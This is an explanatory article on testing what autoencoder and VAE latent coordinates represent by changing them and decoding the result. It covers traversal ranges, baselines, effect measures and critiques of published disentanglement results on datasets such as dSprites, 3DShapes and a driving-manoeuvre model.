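# Testing What an Autoencoder's Latent Code Represents by Changing It and Decoding the Result

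## What does it mean for a latent code to encode a factor?

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and the decoder turns that list back into an image. A small black-and-white picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 pixel values, and researchers commonly give its code ten numbers. Training adjusts both parts, over many images, to reduce the reconstruction error, which is a measure of the difference between the original and the rebuilt image, such as the average squared difference between their pixels. Ten numbers cannot store 4,096 arbitrary pixels, but they can be enough if every picture shows one white shape on a black background, because the picture can be redrawn from the kind of shape, its size, its angle and its position.

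One of the ten numbers in the code may represent the shape's size. Each number is a coordinate, and a property that varies across the images, like size, is a factor. We can test whether a coordinate represents size by changing it, running the decoder, and checking whether the shape has grown and whether anything else has changed. This is called a latent intervention. The result matters to anyone who wants to use the code. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to grasp an object. The robot needs the object's shape and position, and it will be more reliable if the numbers it uses for these don't change when the colour does.

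"Stands for size" can mean several things, and a latent intervention tests only one of them. To see why, it helps to know how a typical autoencoder works.

### The variational autoencoder

Most of the experiments on images use the variational autoencoder (VAE), introduced by Kingma and Welling in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). A plain autoencoder maps each image to a single code, whereas a VAE's encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the code. During training the coordinate takes the value μ + σε, where ε is fresh random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the decoder has to rebuild the image from this noisy code. The designer also chooses in advance a distribution that the codes should follow, called the prior, which by standard choice makes every coordinate an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance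 1.

For each image x, training then maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

Here z is the code, q(z|x) is the distribution of codes that the encoder outputs for the image, p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the image given a code, and p(z) is the prior. The first term measures how probable the original image is, on average, when the decoder works from noisy codes for that image. It is the reconstruction error with the sign reversed. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and equals zero only when the two are the same. The whole expression is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability of the image under the model. Nobody can compute log p(x) directly for a network of this kind, because it involves an integral over every possible code.

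With normal distributions the second term has a simple form. Each coordinate contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2\right)$$

If a coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image, it incurs no penalty for diverging from the prior, but it is useless because the decoder receives noise from the same distribution whatever the image shows. If the encoder instead places an image precisely, at μ = 2 with σ = 0.1, the penalty is about 3.8 nats (a nat is a unit of information, roughly 1.44 bits). A coordinate will therefore carry information only where the improvement in reconstruction outweighs the penalty. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) defines a coordinate as informative if its average divergence from the prior exceeds a chosen threshold. This definition covers only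 what the encoder puts into the coordinate and leaves open what the decoder does with it.

The objective compares the prior with the codes of one image at a time. Pooling the codes of the whole dataset gives the aggregate posterior. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the KL term, averaged over the data, equals the mutual information between image and code (how much information the code carries about the image) plus the divergence of the aggregate posterior from the prior. The penalty therefore pushes both down, but nothing guarantees that the divergence reaches zero, so real codes may leave gaps in regions where codes should be common under the prior.

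### Factors and disentanglement

Suter and colleagues count a property of an image as a factor only if it is a cause of the image and can be changed without affecting the other factors. Colour and shape qualify, since repainting a cube does not change its shape. Factors may still be correlated. If a workshop's 3D printers can make certain shapes only in certain colours, colour and shape will be correlated in photographs of its products, although neither causes the other.

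A representation is disentangled when separate coordinates, or separate groups of coordinates, carry separate factors. Some factors are easier to represent with a group than with one number. An angle, for example, is often easier to represent as a sine and a cosine. Disentanglement also requires more than statistical independence among the coordinates. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) point out in *β-VAE* that principal component analysis, a method of compressing data, can produce uncorrelated coordinates that match no factor a person would recognise. Locatello and colleagues found no formal definition accepted across the field, and the scores that researchers use do not always agree on which models are disentangled.

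The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues proposed, was an attempt to get disentangled codes without telling the model what the factors are. It changes one thing in the VAE objective, multiplying the KL term by a number β greater than 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The training objective now penalizes information in the code more heavily, so the code has to use less of it. On a dataset of faces, with β = 250, Higgins and colleagues found separate coordinates for head direction, emotion and hair style. In an ordinary VAE, the coordinate that turned the head also affected emotion, glasses and apparent gender.

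*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) examines why penalizing information in the code more heavily separates the factors. In one experiment, a blurry dot varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four coordinates, and at some points a small change in the code made the dot jump or appear twice. With β = 150, the model used two coordinates and the dot moved smoothly. The paper's explanation is that some factors help reconstruction more than others. For example, misplacing a shape by a few pixels increases the error more than getting its angle wrong. The researchers checked this explanation with a simplified model that received the true factors through noisy channels and had a limit on total information. Below 5 nats, the model kept only position. It added size at around 6 nats, the right kind of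 shape by 15.4 nats, and rotation by 23.8 nats. Because each factor needs a different amount of precision and a VAE can set precision only for individual coordinates, training somewhat favors giving each factor its own coordinate.

A larger β also blurs the reconstructions, an early sign that the model that reconstructs best may not be the easiest to control.

The early optimism about β-VAE has not held up well. Locatello and colleagues proved that a method that sees only images, and makes no assumptions about the model or the data, cannot reliably find the true factors. Any set of independent factors can be mixed together in infinitely many ways that produce the same distribution of images. They also trained more than 14,000 models, using six methods on eight datasets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and good models seemed impossible to identify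 without labels for the factors. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Moran and Aragam (2026) say that, in principle, identifying the latent variables still requires restricting the form of the model or collecting richer data, for instance from several environments. A β-VAE's coordinates may well match the factors, but researchers need to check whether they do.

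### Images with known factors

Checking is much easier when the factors are known, and researchers have built datasets for the purpose.

| Dataset | Images | What varies, with the number of values |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 737,280 | shape (3), size (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) |
| 3DShapes | 480,000 | floor hue (10), wall hue (10), object hue (10), size (8), shape (4), orientation (15) |
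| MPI3D | 1,036,800 | object colour (6), shape (6) and size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two joint angles of a robot arm (40 each) |
| CelebA | 202,599 | 40 yes-or-no attributes of a face |

*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains generated images of flat white squares, ellipses and hearts on a black background. The *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) shows a coloured object in a simple room. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) introduced MPI3D, which consists of real photographs of a 3D-printed object held by a robot arm in front of three cameras on a closed platform. The paper also provides two rendered simulations of the same scenes for comparison.

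In each of these three datasets, every combination of factor values occurs exactly once, as readers can confirm by multiplying the numbers in the table. The factors are therefore uncorrelated, and every image has another that differs from it in only one factor. So when an experimenter tries to enlarge a heart by changing the code, the dataset contains the image the decoder should produce.

CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has neither property. It has no second photograph of the same face at the same moment with lipstick added. Its attributes are labels that somebody assigned from a person's appearance, and some, like "Attractive", are matters of opinion. The attributes are also correlated, some of them strongly. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.802 between heavy makeup and lipstick, and of −0.789 between lipstick and the label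 "Male".

### Three claims about a code

Suppose someone announces that a model's latent code encodes size. They could mean any of the following.

1. **Prediction claim:** given the code, one can work out the size of the object in the image.
2. **Encoder claim:** if the size of the object in the input image changes, the code changes.
3. **Decoder claim:** if the code changes in the right way, the size of the object in the output image changes.

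The usual evidence for the prediction claim is a probe, a small model that takes the code as input and predicts the factor. A researcher encodes thousands of images whose sizes are known, fits the probe to most of them, and measures its accuracy on the rest. The probe is often deliberately simple. Higgins and colleagues used a linear classifier in their disentanglement score so that the classifier could not untangle the factors itself. Several other well-known scores also test the prediction claim. They measure how well each coordinate predicts each factor, or how much information the two share, and summarise the results in one number.

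A probe can do well even when the encoder claim is false. Suppose a code for CelebA faces records heavy makeup around the eyes but nothing about lips. A probe for lipstick would still do fairly well, because the heavy makeup and lipstick labels have a correlation of 0.802, so the makeup label alone accounts for about 64 per cent of the variance in the lipstick label. But retouching a photograph to add only lipstick would not change the code.

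Testing the encoder claim requires varying the input. Higgins and colleagues compute their score from pairs of images that share the value of one factor and differ at random in the others. They encode both images, take the absolute difference between the codes, average over many pairs, and use a classifier to predict which factor the pairs had in common. If size has its own coordinate, that coordinate will hardly differ within pairs that share a size. Suter and colleagues measure how far the coordinates that are supposed to carry one factor move when an experimenter changes another factor.

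Probe accuracy and the scores computed by varying the input don't depend on the decoder, so they would stay the same if it were replaced with a program that always draws a grey square. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes the encoder and decoder as "two coupled, but independently parameterized models". Training couples them, and if a model reconstructs sizes accurately, information about size must reach the decoder. But accurate reconstruction doesn't show which coordinates carry that information. The encoder might record size in two coordinates while the decoder uses only one, and a probe could then point to the one the decoder doesn't use.

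People who want to edit an image or steer a model rely on the decoder claim. In the ideal model Moran and Aragam describe, changing the "style" coordinate yields images in a different style with the same content. The only direct way to test whether a decoder behaves like this is to change its input and look at the output.

### Observing a value and setting it

Could one not just look at the codes that the encoder already produces, and compare images where coordinate 3 is high with images where it is low? This would be an observation, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl built a theory of causation around the difference between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value. The printers are a good illustration. If they make cubes mostly in red, then seeing that an object is red is a reason to think it is a cube. Painting an object red is no reason to think so. Pearl's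 notation marks the act of setting with the word "do":

$$P(\text{shape} \mid do(\text{colour} = \text{red})) = P(\text{shape}) \neq P(\text{shape} \mid \text{colour} = \text{red})$$

When someone sets a variable, its usual causes no longer affect it. The input image usually determines each coordinate of a latent code, through the encoder. Suppose one coordinate seems to go with lipstick in a model of CelebA faces. The photographs where it is high will mostly show women, most of them in heavy makeup, so we can't tell from them which of these features the coordinate controls. If an experimenter instead encodes a photograph of a man, raises only that coordinate and decodes the result, the change in the output is due to the coordinate, whether it affects only the lips or half the face.

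Suter and colleagues show that when nothing makes the factors vary together, as in datasets like dSprites, observing a factor and setting it lead to the same distribution of images. The distinction still matters for the coordinates of the code, which can be correlated even when the factors are not. Locatello and colleagues found that the coordinates of the mean code, which researchers normally use as the representation, were often correlated even in models whose training penalised such dependence. In a β-VAE, raising β tended to make these correlations worse. If coordinate 3 is correlated with coordinates 5 and 8, for example, images with a high value on coordinate 3 will often have unusual values on the other two as well, so an experimenter who sets coordinate 3 by hand has to decide what to do about them.

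## How is a latent code changed and decoded?

The simplest choice is to leave the other coordinates alone. A standard latent intervention then has seven steps:

1. Encode an image, and take the mean of each coordinate as its code so that the encoder's random noise plays no part.
2. Decode this code unchanged and keep the picture as a baseline.
3. Pick a coordinate.
4. Choose a new value for it.
5. Put the new value into a copy of the code, leaving every other number as it was.
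6. Decode the copy.
7. Compare the new picture with the baseline.

A traversal repeats steps 4 to 7 with a series of values for the same coordinate.

Some decoders add their own randomness. *Efficient Flow Matching using Latent Variables* (2025) tests a model that turns random noise into an image, guided by a latent code, and its traversals use the same noise for every picture. If the noise changed too, either the noise or the coordinate could have caused a difference between pictures.

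### Why the baseline is a decoded image

If g is the decoder, z the original code and z′ the changed one, the effect of the intervention is g(z′) − g(z). *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) defines the effect of any input to a neural network in the same way, as the output with that input set by hand minus the output without the intervention.

It may seem more natural to compare the new picture with the original image x. But that difference has two parts:

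$$g(z') - x = \big[g(z') - g(z)\big] + \big[g(z) - x\big]$$

The second bracket is the reconstruction error, which is present even when the code is unchanged. Suppose an image shows a cylinder 22 pixels wide, and the model reconstructs it as 21 pixels wide. Changing one coordinate of the code makes the decoded cylinder 25 pixels wide. The change has widened the cylinder by 4 pixels, but comparing the result with the original image gives only 3. By the same comparison, changing a dead coordinate, one whose value the decoder ignores, would seem to shrink the cylinder by 1 pixel.

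Reconstruction error can involve a whole factor. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, show a β-VAE trained on dSprites that recorded position and size but ignored orientation. Its reconstruction of a tilted heart will usually have the wrong tilt, so comparing the decoded result with the original would show a rotation whichever coordinate the experimenter changed. Kim and Mnih print the originals in one row, the reconstructions in the next and the traversals below, so readers can see what was lost before any coordinate was changed.

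### The starting code

Encoding an image and then changing one coordinate of its code shows what that coordinate does to that image. One can also draw the starting code at random from the prior, as *The Transitive Information Theory and its Application to Deep Generative Models* (2022) does, but then nobody knows in advance what the picture will show. For handwritten digits, the researchers had to keep drawing codes until they got a 9. They didn't filter the draws for 3DShapes, so the traversals they compare begin from different objects.

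*Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder* (2021) sets all the other coordinates to zero, the centre of the prior. This gives every coordinate the same starting point, though there may be no real image with that code. A single starting code also shows a coordinate's effect only around that code. Because decoders are not linear, a coordinate that smoothly enlarges a small cube may do something else to a large ball, so a test needs many starting images.

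### Four ways to choose the new value

| Rule | New value of the coordinate | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Set a constant | The same number for every image | What does the decoder draw when the coordinate has this value? |
| Shift by standard deviations | The old value plus a multiple of the coordinate's standard deviation | What does a change of typical size do to this image? |
| Copy from another image | The value in the other image's code | Does this coordinate carry what differs between the two images? |
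| Draw from the aggregate posterior | A value from the code of a randomly chosen image | How much does the coordinate matter, on average, over the values it really takes? |

Setting a latent value to the same constant for every image makes the images easy to compare after the intervention, but the size of the change varies. If the constant is 2, a value that starts at 1.9 changes by only 0.1, while one that starts at −1.5 changes by 3.5.

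A shift avoids this if it is clear which standard deviation is meant. *dpVAEs* (2019) moves coordinates by up to 5 standard deviations either way, using the standard deviation of the aggregate posterior, which reflects how much the coordinate varies across the dataset. *Efficient Flow Matching using Latent Variables* also goes 5 standard deviations either way, but uses the σ that the encoder outputs for the image, which measures how precisely the model has recorded that image. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 across the dataset and a σ of 0.1 for one image, the first sweep is 10 units long and the second is 1.

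Copying works especially well on datasets such as 3DShapes, where an experimenter can choose two images that differ only in object size and copy one coordinate's value from the large object's code into the small object's code. If that coordinate carries all the information about size, the result should look like the reconstruction of the large object. If nothing changes, the information about size must be elsewhere in the code. With photographs of faces, copying a value can still show what the coordinate carries, but there is no target image to compare with the result.

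Drawing a coordinate's new value from the aggregate posterior amounts to copying it from a random image's code, with the encoder's noise included. Kim and Mnih describe how to do this by picking an image at random, sampling a code from the encoder's distribution for it, and keeping only the coordinate of interest. It is faster to encode a batch of images and shuffle that coordinate's values among them. Kim and Mnih shuffled every coordinate this way to train a model with more independent coordinates, but shuffling just one is a latent intervention on the whole batch.

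The draw also determines how much weight each possible value gets when averaging. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume by default that every value in a coordinate's range is equally likely, but recommend using a better distribution if one is known. The aggregate posterior is a natural candidate because it gives little weight to values that real images rarely produce. Copying and drawing both guarantee a realistic value for the coordinate, but the decoder may never have been trained on that value in combination with the other numbers.

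### The customary range

Many traversals run from −3 to 3 because the usual prior puts 99.7 per cent of a coordinate's values in that range. If the codes followed the prior, these traversals would cover almost all the values in use and very few others.

The coordinates of a latent code often don't have a standard deviation of 1. Vemishetty and Arora (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, trained VAEs on 1.4 million pictures of white squares, circles and triangles, and found that some coordinates had a standard deviation far below 1. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.2, a value of 3 is 15 standard deviations from the centre. If it is changed from −3 to 3 in seven equal steps, only the middle picture is decoded from a value that the encoder normally produces. Vemishetty and Arora set the range for each coordinate by taking its smallest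 and largest values in a batch of 128 images and multiplying them by 1.5.

A small spread can also mean that the coordinate carries no information, because the encoder outputs roughly the same mean for every image. *Rate-Distortion Optimization Guided Autoencoder for Isometric Embedding in Euclidean Latent Space* (2019) compares traversals of coordinates ranked by their variance. Changing the top three altered the picture a lot, changing those ranked just below twentieth had a smaller but visible effect, and changing those ranked just below two-hundredth made almost no difference.

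Ranges can also be far too wide. *Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder* sweeps each coordinate from −10 to 10, and half of that range lies beyond ±5, where a standard normal variable falls less than once in a million draws. It is safer to plot the encoded values of each coordinate and sweep between, say, their 1st and 99th percentiles. The plot also shows whether the values form clusters with a gap between them, which a minimum and maximum cannot show.

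### A worked traversal

In the green cylinder example, suppose the model has ten coordinates and was trained on 3DShapes. All the numbers are illustrative. The unchanged code decodes to a cylinder 21 pixels wide with a hue of 110 degrees on the colour wheel. In that code, coordinate 3 is 0.5, coordinate 5 is −0.2 and coordinate 8 is 0.1. The experimenter sweeps each of them from −2 to 2, the range the encoded images cover, and measures the cylinder's width and hue in every picture. The other four factors (shape, orientation, floor hue and wall hue) stay the same throughout.

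| New value | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 5 | Coordinate 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 15 px, 110° | 17 px, 61° | 21 px, 110° |
| −1 | 17 px, 110° | 19 px, 88° | 21 px, 110° |
| 0 | 20 px, 110° | 21 px, 115° | 21 px, 110° |
| 1 | 22 px, 110° | 24 px, 142° | 21 px, 110° |
| 2 | 25 px, 110° | 26 px, 169° | 21 px, 110° |

Changing coordinate 3 makes the cylinder grow steadily without changing its colour. Changing coordinate 5 also makes it grow, but turns it from yellow-green towards blue-green. Wang and Yao (2024) interpret traversals the same way in *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective*, treating factors as still entangled if more than one changes. Even when a traversal changes only one factor, other coordinates may affect that factor too, as the table shows for size, which changes with both coordinates.

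Changing coordinate 8 has no visible effect on the decoded image. The decoder may ignore this coordinate, but the sweep may also have covered too small a range, or the starting image may be unable to show the effect. For example, a coordinate that rotates an object in place would not visibly change a plain ball.

Flat traversals like this are common. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a β-VAE with ten continuous coordinates on handwritten digits. In their tests on the digit 8, one coordinate controlled rotation, another controlled size, and the other eight had no discernible effect. In *Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder*, an ordinary VAE had 2 very active coordinates and 30 that did almost nothing. Sometimes the flatness is intended. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) describes a model of galaxy images in which some coordinates are trained to follow known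 properties, such as the galaxy's radius. Moving the remaining coordinates made no noticeable difference because the trained ones already captured the important information.

The effect of changing the code can also differ along the sweep. One of the models in *The Transitive Information Theory and its Application to Deep Generative Models* varied the style of a handwritten 9 over part of the range, then turned it into a different digit at the end, which a shorter sweep would have missed.

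### How the practice developed

In *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network* (2015), Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues built a network to redraw a face from a new angle. They trained it on small batches of images that differed in only one way, such as the direction of the light. For each batch, they chose one coordinate to represent the change and replaced every other coordinate with its average over the batch. The decoder could therefore use only the chosen coordinate to reproduce the differences between images. To test the result, they encoded a single face and moved the coordinate for vertical angle smoothly from −15 to 15, leaving the other 199 unchanged.

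For comparison, they also used a network trained in the ordinary way, where no coordinate had an assigned meaning. To choose which coordinate to change, they encoded a batch of faces that differed only in horizontal angle and picked the coordinate that varied most. This step tested the encoder. They then tested the decoder by changing that coordinate, and the ordinary network redrew the face much less successfully than the network with assigned coordinates.

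The following year, *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to turn random numbers into images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. InfoGAN adds a reward for making some of those numbers recoverable from the image. Its traversals start from randomly drawn codes, since it has no encoder trained to rebuild images. For handwritten digits, one number came to control slant and another width. Both ranged from −1 to 1 in training, but the researchers varied them from −2 to 2 to see whether the pattern continued, and still got sensible digits.

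Higgins and colleagues compared all of these models with β-VAE in 2017. In their pictures of chairs and faces, β-VAE captured factors that the others missed or mixed together, such as the style of a chair's legs. But they didn't test all the models the same way. For the VAEs, they started from encoded images and swept latent values from −3 to 3. For InfoGAN, they reprinted pictures from its original paper, which started from random codes and covered a different range. In 2018, Burgess and colleagues also started from an encoded image and swept from −3 to 3, and later researchers often cite them for this method.

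In all this work, people judged the pictures by eye. Kim and Mnih accept that a traversal can reveal a failure, but they think it is unsuitable for comparing methods, because for a fair comparison someone would have to inspect many traversals across starting images, random seeds and stages of training. In their own results on 3DShapes, for example, the best models separated the factors well, but across many seeds both methods they compared had trouble separating shape from size.

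### Measuring a sweep: a model of driving manoeuvres

Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, measure the sweeps instead. They trained a VAE to generate motorway manoeuvres, using about 44,600 real ones from Germany. Each manoeuvre is a record of a nearby car's sideways position and speed at 100 moments. The code has ten coordinates, z₀ to z₉, and training ties z₀ to the type of manoeuvre, such as cutting in from the left. A fixed procedure extracts twelve physical quantities from any manoeuvre, real or generated.

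The sweeps start from the average training code and move one coordinate by up to 3 of its own standard deviations in either direction, which avoids the problem with a fixed range. To find the direction of the effect, Mammen and colleagues calculate the correlation between the shift and each physical quantity. A value near 1 or −1 means the quantity rises or falls steadily as the coordinate increases. To find the shape, they fit polynomials to the response and find the lowest degree that fits well. Degree 1 means doubling the shift doubles the effect. To measure the size, they add a small amount such as 0.2 to the coordinate, compare the output with the decoding of the unchanged code, and divide the change in each quantity by its standard deviation across the population. They treat a change above 0.1 standard deviations as large enough to matter in practice.

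They also trained probes to predict the quantities from the code. The table shows some of their probe results next to the effects of adding 0.2. R² is the share of a quantity's variance that a prediction accounts for.

| Quantity | Linear probe, whole code (R²) | Non-linear probe, whole code (R²) | Best single coordinate (R²) | Largest change after adding 0.2 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
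| Starting speed | 0.94 | 0.98 | z₅, 0.76 | 0.16 (z₅) |
| Final speed | 0.95 | 0.98 | z₅, 0.75 | 0.16 (z₅) |
| Final sideways position | 0.96 | 0.99 | z₉, 0.64 | 0.11 (z₉) |
| Change in speed | 0.76 | 0.89 | z₄, 0.51 | 0.14 (z₄) |
| Acceleration before the lane change | 0.20 | 0.63 | z₇, 0.12 | below 0.1 |
| Time left after the lane change | 0.11 | 0.66 | z₁, 0.06 | below 0.1 |

For speed and final position, changing the coordinate that best predicts the quantity also changes the quantity. A non-linear probe can recover much of the information about how long each phase lasts, but changing any one of the tested coordinates shifts a duration by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The probe's success could therefore mislead someone into expecting that one of these coordinates adjusts the timing.

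The correlations are largest for the same coordinates, at 0.87 for z₀ (associated with the starting sideways position), 0.87 for z₅, 0.80 for z₉ and 0.71 for z₄. None of the other six exceeds 0.39. Mammen and colleagues mention five responsive coordinates in the paper's text, but list only these four in the results. They take the agreement as confirmation that the associations found by the probes reflect what the decoder does.

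The correlations may describe the encoded manoeuvres rather than the decoded sweeps, in which case they would only repeat the probe results. For a straight-line prediction from one variable, R² is the square of the correlation. Squaring the four correlations gives 0.76, 0.76, 0.64 and 0.50, and the probe scores for the same coordinates are 0.76, 0.76, 0.64 and 0.51. The square of 0.39 is 0.15, which is also the best probe score among the other six coordinates. There is no obvious reason for a sweep from one starting code to reproduce the probe scores so closely.

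The polynomial fits are also hard to interpret. Mammen and colleagues say they chose a degree from 1 to 3 with an R² above 0.95, but the fits they report have degree 4 and an R² between 0.34 and 0.77, so no simple curve describes the response across all manoeuvres. When they fitted each type of manoeuvre separately, degrees of 1 to 3 were enough, but the degree depended on the type, so an engineer would need a different rule for each. For example, final position needed only a straight line when a car left the lane to the left, but a cubic when a car cut across several lanes.

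## How is the effect of a change measured?

Mammen and colleagues could calculate a car's speed from the decoded manoeuvre. Pictures are harder to measure because no single pixel holds an object's size or hue. A researcher without labels for the factors can still measure how much the picture changed, or re-encode the new picture and see which latent coordinates moved. With labels, the researcher can also check whether the intended factor changed and the others stayed the same.

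### The size and spread of the pixel change

The most direct measure is the distance between the baseline picture and the one decoded from the changed code. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, average it over many images and call the result the causal effect strength (CES) of a coordinate:

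$$\text{CES}(i)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\|g(z)-g(z'_i)\|^2\,\big]$$

Here z is the code of image x, g is the decoder, and z′ᵢ is the same code with coordinate i set to a new value. Roy and colleagues try values from −3 to 3.

Computing the squared pixel distance between the images decoded before and after a change requires only a trained model and some images, but very different changes in the image can produce nearly the same value. For example, if pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and a white square of 10 by 10 pixels moves clear of its old position, 100 pixels turn black and another 100 turn white, so the squared distance is 200. Brightening all 4,096 pixels of the image by 0.22 gives about 198.

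Roy and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add a measure of how concentrated the change is, which they call specificity. They divide the squared change at each pixel by the total, which gives shares p that add up to 1, and take the inverse of the entropy of those shares:

$$S(i)=\frac{1}{H+\varepsilon},\qquad H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If the change is spread evenly over N pixels, H is log N. With natural logarithms, an even change to 100 pixels has a specificity of 0.22, and an even change to all 4,096 has 0.12. The typical value on dSprites was about 0.19, which corresponds to an even change over about 190 pixels. High specificity is not always desirable. A coordinate that controls only the floor hue in 3DShapes must change a large part of the picture, so its specificity will be low.

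Recording where the output changes is more informative. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* describes a method that computes the variance of each output value over a traversal, then averages it over many starting images. For pictures, this gives one heat map per coordinate. If the decoder is roughly linear over the traversal, the variance at a pixel is the square of the decoder's slope there times the variance of the values tried. Doubling the length of the traversal therefore quadruples the result, although the coordinate is the same. In the paper's experiments, ranges centred on each image's own code were better at finding informative coordinates than one fixed range for all images.

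A fixed range also distorts CES. In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) correct their earlier measure by sweeping each coordinate 3 of its standard deviations in either direction. If the decoder is linear and the measure is proportional to the distance, the old range overstated the effect of a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.1 by a factor of ten.

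They set the standard deviation to whichever is larger, the spread of the encoder's means across the dataset or the typical σ for one image. They expect values near 0.1 to be common under a strong KL penalty. That seems doubtful, because the penalty pushes the codes towards the prior, where the two variances add up to 1, so the larger standard deviation would be at least about 0.7. The correction should matter most for coordinates whose codes have ended up far from the prior.

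### Pixel effect and disentanglement in 90 models

In the 2025 paper, Roy and colleagues tested whether a coordinate with a large effect on the picture also tends to carry a single factor. They trained six kinds of model on five datasets, three times each with different random seeds, for 90 training runs. Every code had ten coordinates. The datasets were dSprites, 3DShapes, MPI3D, CelebA and SmallNORB, a set of greyscale photographs of toys. The models were an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE with β = 4, three VAEs with other penalties meant to separate the factors (FactorVAE, β-TC-VAE and DIP-VAE-II), and a VQ-VAE, which replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entries in a learned list called a codebook.

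They compared each model's average CES with its DCI disentanglement score, a measure devised by Eastwood and Williams that tests the prediction claim. To compute it, one trains predictors of the factors on the codes and records how important each coordinate is for predicting each factor. The score is 1 if every coordinate is useful for predicting only one factor.

| Model | dSprites: CES | dSprites: DCI | 3DShapes: CES | 3DShapes: DCI |
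|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 8.23 | 0.10 | 22.85 | 0.67 |
| β-TC-VAE | 8.23 | 0.09 | 22.88 | 0.68 |
| FactorVAE | 7.69 | 0.10 | 21.34 | 0.75 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 7.88 | 0.17 | 19.51 | 0.87 |
| β-VAE | 5.02 | 0.31 | 18.84 | 0.81 |

The correlation between CES and DCI is −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on 3DShapes. Roy and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between disentanglement and effect strength.

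The correlations rest on very few points, because each point is the average for one kind of model. There are five points for dSprites. There are four for 3DShapes, because the published correlation can be reproduced only by leaving out DIP-VAE-II, one of whose runs gave an infinite DCI score. Including the average of its other two runs changes the correlation to −0.92, so the omission matters little. The dSprites correlation depends heavily on the β-VAE and is only −0.42 without it. The β-TC-VAE and the ordinary VAE are also effectively the same model, because Roy and colleagues gave all three parts of the β-TC-VAE's penalty a weight of 1, which makes the two objectives the same. Their results are almost identical.

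Changing β alone gives clearer evidence. On dSprites, as β rose from 1 to 16, CES fell at every step, from 8.1 to 3.1, while DCI rose from 0.09 to 0.57, with a dip at β = 8. Each setting was run only once. Multiplying the FactorVAE's penalty by eight barely changed either score, so the trade-off may come from how a β-VAE limits information rather than from disentanglement itself. Blur could explain part of the trade-off, since a faint, smeared shape changes the pixels less when it moves. In the 2026 follow-up, which used mostly tabular data, Roy and colleagues found a correlation of −0.886 between the corrected CES and the reconstruction error.

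On CelebA and SmallNORB, the correlations between CES and DCI were 0.18 and 0.49, and neither was statistically significant. On MPI3D, dead coordinates made the DCI calculation fail for several models, so Roy and colleagues instead used the mutual information gap (MIG), which measures how much more information about a factor the best coordinate carries than the second best. Among the five models without a codebook, the β-VAE had both the lowest CES and the lowest MIG, which is the opposite of a trade-off. In their conclusion, they still describe the trade-off as holding on all five datasets.

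Two other claims in the paper's summary conflict with its tables. One is that the VQ-VAE's CES is near zero on every dataset, because a slightly changed code is mapped back to the same codebook entry. The CES is near zero on dSprites, at 0.17, but it is 9.42 on 3DShapes, half the β-VAE's figure, and 1.82 on SmallNORB, where the β-VAE's is 2.37. Larger changes evidently do reach other codebook entries. The other claim is that FactorVAE is the best model on MPI3D, with a MIG of 0.079. DIP-VAE-II has 0.105, and the β-TC-VAE and the ordinary VAE also score higher than FactorVAE.

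### Guessing which coordinate changed

People inspecting traversals look for a recognisable pattern of change, which the distance between two pictures doesn't measure. Zhu, Xu and Tao (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability*, test for such a pattern without labels. They pick a coordinate at random, draw two codes that differ only in that coordinate, decode both and subtract one picture from the other. After doing this 10,000 times, they train a network to predict which coordinate changed from the difference picture. The network's accuracy on pairs it has not seen is the score of the model being tested. For dSprites and 3DShapes, the network trains on only 100 of the pairs, because with many more it might learn to recognise even a messy pattern.

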